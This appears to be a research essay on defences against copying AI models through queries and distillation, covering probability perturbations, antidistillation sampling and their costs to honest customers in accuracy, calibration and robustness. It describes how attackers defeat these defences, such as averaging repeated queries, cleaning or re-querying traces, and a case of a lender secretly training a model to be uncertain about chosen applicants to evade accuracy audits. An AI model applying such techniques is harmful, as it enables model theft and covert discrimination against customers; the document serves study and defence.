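Let r be the share of honest inputs that fall in the perturbed regions, and q the chance that the winning class changes there. The defence then changes a fraction r·q of the answers honest users get. If 2% of inputs fall in the regions and 30% of those get a different answer, the defence changes 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of answers, so accuracy falls by at most 0.6 percentage points.

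The actual loss is a little smaller, because some of the changed answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a two-class model is 95% accurate both inside and outside the perturbed regions. Inside them, 28.5% of answers go from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy falls by 0.54 points, to 94.46%.

The difference can be larger in practice, because perturbations mostly change close calls, which the model often gets wrong anyway. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, studied a defence that shifts the model's probabilities at answer time in a direction meant to harm the copy. One version targeted the closest calls and changed the model's answers to them. Among the wrong answers it changed, the model's second choice was correct 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, so some of the changes corrected errors. On CIFAR-100, the net loss of correct answers was about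 half the number of changed answers.

The average is a poor measure of the effect on people in the perturbed regions. In the two-class example, their chance of a wrong answer rises from 5% to 32%. Suppose one group makes up 1% of the lender's applicants, and half of its members fall in perturbed cells. Then 15% of the group get a different decision, which adds only 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate of changed decisions.

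Medical researchers call a similar problem hidden stratification. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), imaging systems can do well on average and still fail on clinically important groups of patients, and these groups don't always match the information developers have. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer.

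Unlike these developers, an owner who perturbs a model on purpose knows where the regions are and still has the original model. The owner can therefore send the same real inputs to both models and count the differences, without needing correct labels. But a test set of 1,000 inputs would contain only about 20 from the regions and produce only six changed answers, too few to show which group is losing.

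Customers whose inputs the model is least sure about usually lose the most. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the scores that a server returns to suspicious accounts, tuned so that the model keeps a chosen share of its accuracy. At a setting that kept 75% of the accuracy, the noise changed 42.6% of predictions on CIFAR-100, and 72.8% among the fifth of inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores.

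### The same winner with a different probability

An owner can perturb the probabilities without changing any decisions by keeping the winning class the same. Users are still worse off because the probabilities they receive are distorted, which is why *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) measures both the rise in classification errors and the distance between the served and clean probabilities. The utility loss from *Model Privacy*, applied to probabilities, covers only that distance.

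*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an early defence of this kind that kept the protected model's accuracy almost intact. It reports that thieves needed up to 64 times more queries, or got a copy at least 20% less accurate. It also reports that the noise in the probabilities was 1.26 nats (a unit of information) per query on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on handwritten digits.

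For each input, ADS-C calculates the strongest perturbation that leaves the top class unchanged. The served model's accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, while a copy trained on its probabilities lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100. At that setting, the served probabilities differed from the clean ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.8 to 0.9. If the clean model were certain of a class, a divergence of 0.85 would mean that the server reports a probability of e^(−0.85), or 43%, for that class.

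Ullah and Khojasteh argue that this loss falls almost entirely on the attacker, because honest customers of a classifier read only the label. They accept that customers who use the full probabilities lose out too. But an attacker can also use only the labels, and a copy trained that way reached 47.01% accuracy, against 47.34% for one trained on clean probabilities. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) had already noted this limit of defences that preserve the top answer.

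Doctors and lenders often need the probability itself. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease, and a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least 10%. Of 1,000 patients, half have a true risk of 5% and half a risk of 15%, and the original model gets both right. The owner now adds secret offsets of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance:

| True risk | Served risk | Patients | Treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
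| 15% | 25% | 250 | yes |
| 15% | 5% | 250 | no |
| 5% | 15% | 250 | yes |
| 5% | 0% | 250 | no |

Every served risk is below 50%, so the model still predicts "healthy" for all 1,000 patients, and its accuracy is still 90%. But the treated and untreated groups now have the same true risk of 10%, so the doctor's choice of whom to treat is no better than random.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains how to measure this loss. With n patients and a treatment threshold t, the net benefit of a model is

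(true positives)/n − (false positives)/n · t/(1 − t).

With the original model, the doctor treats 75 patients who have the disease and 425 who don't, for a net benefit of 0.075 − 0.425/9 = 0.028. With the perturbed model, the doctor treats 50 who have it and 450 who don't, and the net benefit is zero. Hoessly shows that a model is better than treating nobody only if the fraction of patients above the threshold who have the disease is greater than t, and better than treating everyone only if the fraction below the threshold who have it is less than t. The perturbed model meets neither condition.

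The perturbation also makes rankings less reliable. The original model always ranks a patient with a 15% risk above one with a 5% risk, but the perturbed model does so only 75% of the time.

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. In the example, it rises from zero to 0.0875. For comparison, *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) reduced its model's error from 0.089 to 0.033 by recalibrating it. This mainly helped to decide which crash records the model could classify alone and which a person should review. *ConfTriage* (2026), which sends uncertain lung scans to a specialist model, proves that the extra risk of such a system depends on how far its probabilities are from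 the true ones and on how often it sends the wrong cases onward.

Hoessly notes that users can often fix miscalibration without building a new model, by adjusting the probabilities to match observed outcomes. This works poorly against secret offsets because, in a population with many levels of risk, the patients for whom the model returns a risk of 15% are a mixture of those at 5% and those at 25%, and recalibration would give them all the same adjusted risk.

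### Lowering confidence in a chosen region

An attack on customers uses almost the same training method as the secret grid. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest lender who trains a model to be uncertain about particular applicants, then puts them through slow reviews or asks them for more documents without openly refusing them.

Inside the chosen region, the training target gives the correct class a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/C, where C is the number of classes, and divides the rest equally among the others. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the correct class gets 0.6. The model therefore keeps its accuracy and passes audits that check only accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner can always construct a network that shifts the scores inside a chosen box without changing them elsewhere, although finer control takes more neurons.

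One proposed remedy is to have an auditor check calibration on a reference dataset that covers the suspicious region. The company uses a cryptographic proof to show that it ran its real model, without revealing the weights. An honest owner who perturbs regions to stop thieves could fail the same audit, and would have to tell the auditor about the perturbations to explain why.

### The conflict with resistance to adversarial examples

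A less smooth model can also be easier to fool. Let m be the gap between the top two scores for an input, and suppose this gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. The winner can't change until the gap reaches zero, so the answer is safe within a distance of

m/L.

If the gap between two scores is m = 0.6 and can change by at most L = 2 per unit of input distance, the safe distance is m/L = 0.3. A defence that raises L to 4 reduces it to 0.15. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the usual version, in which L limits the change in the whole list of scores. For straight-line distance, the gap between two scores can then change by up to √2·L per unit, so the guaranteed safe distance is m/(√2·L). They stress that a large gap is not evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

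An owner who wants such guarantees therefore trains the network to keep L small, which is the opposite of this defence. Conversely, some adversarially trained models were easier to copy. An owner who uses one L for the whole model has to use the steepest slope anywhere, so a rough region can weaken the guarantees even if it is far from any customer's inputs. Measuring L separately around each input avoids this but takes more work.

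A smaller guarantee doesn't always mean the model is easier to fool. In the lender's model, the first applicant has an approval probability of 0.93 and a guarantee of about 0.24. Trained-in offsets of ±0.1 create steep ramps between cells, which reduce the guarantee to between 0.02 and 0.04. But the offsets can only change a decision where the original probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and this applicant is at least 0.30 from any such point. The original boundary was 0.36 away, so the applicant has lost little.

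Borderline applicants lose much more. For an applicant in the middle of a cell with a probability of 0.56, no change smaller than 0.033 could originally turn approval into refusal. If their cell has an offset of +0.1 and the next one has −0.1, a change of 0.02 is enough. Even if nobody is attacking the model, an applicant could be refused for reporting a slightly higher income.

### Why roughness can look like robustness

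Tests may miss this weakness, or even make the rough model look harder to fool. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. In a rough model, the local gradient mostly reflects the perturbation, so following it changes the input in useless directions and the attack fails. Researchers call this gradient masking.

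In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, was meant to stop networks from behaving almost linearly, a goal close to making them less smooth. It turned each pixel value into a series of yes-or-no steps. A CIFAR-10 classifier that used it kept 50% accuracy when the encoding's designers attacked it, changing each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp to calculate gradients. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80%, but the new attack reduced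 this to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% from adversarial training alone.

Researchers have attacked random defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. An attacker could treat the lender's offsets similarly by comparing the average answers of two neighbouring blocks of 25 cells. Near the decision boundary, the original slope makes these averages differ by up to 0.18, while the leftover offsets contribute only about 0.03. A thief's surrogate that has smoothed away the offsets would also supply useful gradients for creating examples to try on the original model.

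The paper lists warning signs of masked gradients. For example, attacks without access to the model's internals may work better than attacks with it, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they warn that a defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masked gradients.

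Gradient masking has continued to distort tests of robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress images to remove adversarial changes. Replacing the gradient of one defence with random noise made little difference to the result, which suggests that its apparent robustness came from masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers trained on voting data were so confident that numerical rounding reduced their gradients to zero, which made them look more robust than they were. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how researchers broke all 13 defences they examined from 2018 to 2020 by adapting their attacks to each one.

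Athalye and colleagues add that a model is no more robust if making an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. A defence against copying can be worthwhile even if it only makes the attack more expensive, because the attacker may pay for every query. An owner can't use the same reasoning to argue that a rough model resists adversarial examples.

### A commercial package

Model owners can already buy chips with software that perturbs a model's probabilities. NXP's *Security for Machine Learning Package* (2025), application note AN12867, describes functions that do this at answer time for models running on the company's processors. The 2020 version has the same functions, formula and recommended settings.

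The first function, addNoise, adds random noise to each probability, drawn again for every answer. The second, addPseudoNoiseSin, always makes the same change to the same probability:

new = old + 0.05 + 0.1 · sin(50 · (old − 0.09)).

One function in the package changes a probability by between −0.05 and +0.15 before the package rescales the results to add up to 1. If this function or a second one would change the winning class, the package swaps the original winner back into first place. A third function rounds the probabilities and can affect the winner. Rounding to the nearest quarter, for example, turns 0.45 and 0.55 into a tie at 0.5.

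The sine formula keeps the predicted label but can reverse the order of two cases. Suppose a two-class model gives one applicant a probability of 0.81 and another 0.88. After applying the formula and rescaling, the server returns 0.84 for the first and 0.79 for the second. A bank that reviews everyone below 0.80 by hand would review the stronger applicant and approve the weaker one automatically.

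When customers don't need precise probabilities, NXP recommends addNoise with a range of at least 0.2, which means noise between −0.1 and +0.1 or wider. When they do, it suggests the sine formula, or noise or rounding with a setting below 0.2. NXP considers the first option the strongest, but an attacker can weaken it by repeating queries and averaging the results. The sine formula resists this attack, but it is printed in the manual, so an attacker can use it to build a lookup table like the one Tang and colleagues tested.

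To measure the protection, NXP copied a model with 125,000, 250,000 and 1 million queries and compared how much accuracy the copies lost under each function. For reference, it included a copy trained only on the winning labels, because the functions are meant to make the probabilities no more useful to a thief than the labels are. NXP claims a considerable increase in the number of queries but doesn't say how large, and concludes that the method "offers some protection against the attack".

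The package also defends against adversarial examples by making the model smoother. It blurs and slightly rotates the input, classifies each version, and takes a majority vote. The two defences don't conflict because the noise added against extraction never moves the decision boundary. An owner who trains perturbations into the weights would lose this separation between the defences unless the training preserved the top class for every input, including those the owner never tested.

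### Retraining and changing customers

The owner also has to pay for training the perturbations into the model. Ullah and Khojasteh note that training-time defences need the original data and computing time, which can make them impractical for large models. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours for training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large language model. The recipe starts from a finished model, so it should take far less computing than training a new one, but even 1% of that figure is about 308,000 GPU-hours. The owner has to repeat the training and the tests for lost accuracy after every update. By comparison, adding noise to the answers needs only one random number per class for each query.

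Customers can also change after the owner has chosen the regions. Suppose the lender finds cells that contained none of its last 10,000 applicants. If future applicants resemble past ones, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of them will fall there. That bound may not hold after the lender starts offering student loans or a recession lowers incomes. If the share of honest inputs in the perturbed regions rises from 2% to 6% and the chance of a changed answer stays at 30%, the maximum loss triples to 1.8 points. Most of that loss falls on the new applicants, for whom the original model was probably already less reliable.

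Tests on old data can't detect losses for customers whose inputs look different from that data. Cheng and colleagues, for example, define usefulness to honest customers as agreement between the defended and original models on the owner's training data.

The owner could monitor how many live queries land in the perturbed regions and switch back to the original model if the number rises. However, an extraction attack would raise it too, since thieves often send unusual inputs. The owner would have to work out whether the new traffic comes from a thief or a new group of customers before removing the defence.

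## Does the method carry over to large language models?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. Customers usually see only the drawn text. An attacker can send prompts, collect the responses and train a smaller model to continue each prompt as the victim did. This is called distillation, and papers on it call the victim the teacher and the surrogate the student. The responses most useful to the attacker include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final answer.

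In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt, which looks harmless, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. Some services that resold access also mixed these prompts with unrelated customers' requests. An owner therefore can't rely on attackers sending unusual inputs, and perturbing only the answers to inputs unlike customers' prompts would affect few of the attackers' queries.

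### What is left of the smoothness argument

The query counts for classifiers depended on nearby inputs having similar answers, but similar prompts often have different answers. "17 × 23" and "17 × 24" differ by one character, and the answers are 391 and 408. A correct language model is therefore already rough in this sense. To copy one, attackers start with a model that can already use language and do some arithmetic, and use the victim's responses to improve how it works through problems, rather than looking up the nearest recorded answer.

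The number of queries may then matter much less. In an October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues distilled a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. The copy's average accuracy on six tests was 60.70% after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000. After 10,000 queries, its responses were also more repetitive and less like the victim's. A defence that multiplies the number of queries needed would not have slowed this attacker. But the attack may just have used the extra data badly, since the laboratories that Anthropic accused evidently thought millions of exchanges were worth collecting.

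Drawing tokens at random also hides small perturbations. Suppose the victim continues a sentence with "so" 60% of the time, and the owner trains it to raise that to 70% in one secret region. The attacker needs about 100 draws at the same point in the text to notice the difference. But a surrogate that never learns the difference works just as well, because "so" and the alternative are both acceptable.

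Larger perturbations harm customers quickly. If a perturbation causes one mistake per 1,000 tokens on average, a response of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A probability of 0.45 might be shifted slightly without harm, but any change to the answer to a multiplication makes it wrong. An owner can vary the wording safely, but a thief who wants the model's abilities doesn't care about wording. The owner could instead perturb the reasoning trace, which customers may read less closely than the final answer.

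### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence, ADS, that perturbs a model's responses as it writes them, without retraining it. The owner doesn't know which surrogate the attacker will train, so ADS uses a small public model as a proxy.

1. The owner computes g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights most increases its loss on a set of test problems.
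2. They save a second proxy whose weights have moved a tiny distance ε along g, so it is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Before each token, the server runs both proxies and gives every possible token the score Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy)/ε.
4. It draws the token with probability proportional to p^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ), where p is the victim's probability, τ is the usual temperature setting and λ is the strength of the defence.

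The score estimates how much the proxy's loss would rise if it trained on that token. Suppose the victim gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, with τ = 1. If λΔ is 0.5 for the second token and zero for the first, the second token's probability rises to 0.41.

Savani and colleagues protected a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one 3-billion-parameter model as the proxy and a different one as the surrogate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the victim could keep 70% accuracy while a surrogate trained on its traces did worse than it would have without distillation. Raising the victim's temperature, which makes its choices more random, had the same effect only after the victim's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

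Accuracy understates the harm to customers because it counts only the final answer. In one trace, the victim at about 71% accuracy responded to a question about a painter's sales with stray words such as "fiber" and a statement that its role was to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other), before giving a clear and correct solution. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes incoherent grammar and loops of repeated tokens under ADS, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched language in response to English questions.

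Savani and colleagues also tried random perturbations, which they describe as a strong baseline. They shuffled the scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, so the perturbations stayed the same size but were no longer aimed at the surrogate. This is probably the closest test of random perturbation on a language model, but the noise changed from token to token and had no fixed regions.

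### What the copy recovers

The first tests assumed that the attacker trains on every response as it arrives. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues let the attacker give more weight to responses that most improve the surrogate on a separate set of problems. They also tested a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the victim's next-token probabilities with those of a small model. If the victim gives the right token 90% and the small model gives it 30%, with one alternative token, their blend gives it about 55%. The results on GSM8K were:

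| Defence | Victim's accuracy | Copy, ordinary training | Copy, weighted training | Time to write a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Against weighted training, ADS cost the victim about as many points as it cost the copy, and customers waited nearly three times as long.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used an even simpler cleaning method in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, deleting repeated passages from the ADS traces before training. This required no extra queries and made the copy more accurate than the undistilled surrogate at every setting where the victim kept at least 70% accuracy. With twice as many queries, the attacker could ask again after wrong answers, and the copy recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings.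 Where the service let the attacker choose how a response begins, starting each one with the word "First" raised accuracy by about five more points.

An attacker who asks again must know which answers are wrong, which is easy for mathematics problems with published solutions and much harder for essays. But Libon and colleagues point out that customers who need a correct answer also have to ask again, so an attacker can reasonably use as many queries per problem as customers do. With that many queries, the copy recovered nearly completely at the stronger settings too. This resembles Mori and colleagues' limit, which ties the copy's error to the loss that customers accept.

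### The version for classifiers

Many classifiers return all their class probabilities, so a perturbation reaches the surrogate without the randomness of sampled text. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore expected ADS to work better on classifiers, but it worked worse when used unchanged. On CIFAR-100, one setting lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 5.9 points and the victim's by 12.2, because ADS applied the same strength λ to clear decisions and close calls.

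ADS-C instead sets the strength separately for each input. Let gap_j be the difference between the log-probabilities of the winning class and a rival j, and let c_j be how fast the perturbation closes that gap as λ rises. The server uses the smallest value of

(gap_j − m)/c_j

over all rivals that are gaining, but never less than zero or more than the λ the owner asked for. The constant m = 0.05 keeps a small lead for the winner. Suppose the owner asks for λ = 0.5 and the only gaining rival has a gap of 2 and c = 10. Full strength would close the gap by 5 and change the answer, so the server uses 0.195 instead.

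At the strongest setting tested, the victim's accuracy stayed the same and the copies lost between 13 and 30 points:

| Task | Copy of undefended model | Copy of ADS-C | Accuracy the victim would lose to do the same damage with plain ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 51.80% | 32.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 29.95% | 27.5 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 47.84% | 34.51% | 22.2 points |

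One variant also works against attackers who train only on the labels, and it is closer to random regional perturbation. For 10% of inputs, the server drops the limit and lets the label change. A fixed seed picks these inputs, so repeating a query doesn't help. On CIFAR-100, the victim lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and a copy trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the victim lost 7.9 points and the copy fell from 81.6% to 73.1%. Ullah and Khojasteh explain that the surrogate learns these consistent errors instead of averaging them away. The seed chooses only which inputs to perturb, while the proxy determines the direction, so the errors on similar inputs probably point the same way, an advantage that independent random offsets would lack.

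ADS-C's guarantee has no useful equivalent for text. If a language model always wrote its most probable token and the defence preserved that token, the text would be identical to the undefended model's, so the defence wouldn't affect a copy trained on it. If the model draws tokens at random, the defence can preserve the most probable token and still change how often customers get the others.

### Defences trained into the model

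Some defences do change a language model's weights or add trained parts to it. Allouah and colleagues describe DOGe, which retrains only the last layer of the victim model to make its outputs differ as much as possible from those of a proxy model. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, DOGe's traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a matrix that transforms the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. The victim's accuracy on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, and copies got substantially worse even though the attacker also trained on correct answers. This defence targets attackers who train on the victim's scores, and Libon and colleagues note that few deployed models now expose token probabilities. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters*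 also adjusts the scores of a frozen model, aiming to keep the traces fluent.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and rewrite its reasoning traces, among them *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) and *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). The second reports weaker copies when the surrogate models had up to 32 billion parameters. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) notes that stronger antidistillation protection often makes answers less accurate and their language less natural. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) perturbs the style of the traces, and copies trained on them stayed worse after the attacker paraphrased the traces with a model.

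None of these defences trains random perturbations into chosen regions. Each either aims its changes at a proxy or alters the wording of every trace. No published language-model defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a secret map of regions.

### One benchmark, several attacks

Liu and colleagues tested whether a defence that works against one attack also works against others. Their benchmark covers six attacks and ten defences. Three defences detect suspicious queries, three try to degrade the copy, three embed a hidden signal that should survive in the copy, and one tests whether a finished model was derived from the victim. In the defence tests, the attacker sent 1,000 queries to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a 7-billion-parameter surrogate.

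They tried the spoiling defences against three attacks. SeqKD is plain distillation on a fixed set of prompts. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups to the victim's answers. SODA trains a SeqKD copy further, to prefer the victim's responses to its own. The table gives the copy's average accuracy on six tests:

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
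|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

ADS had the largest effect, lowering the QEDKS copy's score by 3.5 points. It lowered the SeqKD copy's score by less than a point and slightly raised the SODA copy's. Trace Rewriting lowered all three scores, by at most 0.8 points. The table has no error bars, so differences this small may be chance.

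The weak results may partly reflect weak attacks. Even without a defence, the SeqKD copy's responses scored about zero for similarity to the victim's, which is roughly what unrelated texts get, so a defence had little similarity to reduce. Most of the prompts also came from ordinary conversations, whereas Savani and colleagues tested ADS on mathematics, where the intermediate steps matter more.

The other kinds of defence were just as uneven. Two of the three query detectors flagged all the QEDKS traffic but at most 5% of the SeqKD traffic, whose prompts resembled ordinary ones. The hidden signals didn't reliably survive training, and the descent test tended to rank unrelated models above real copies. Liu and colleagues tested only the hidden signals against attackers who rewrite responses. Translating the responses into French and back weakened one signal but lowered the copy's accuracy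 from 58.05% to 48.62%.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic lists four responses to distillation. It runs classifiers that look for attack patterns in traffic, shares indicators with other companies and the authorities, checks some types of account more strictly, and is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for training a copy.

Libon and colleagues describe some measures already in use. According to leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the service can add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions and summarise the model's reasoning between tool calls. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning. Summaries give only partial protection, since Allouah and colleagues found that surrogates trained on summaries from commercial models still gained some ability.

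None of these accounts mentions random perturbation by region. Anthropic says its planned safeguards include model-level changes and should not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it has not explained how they work.
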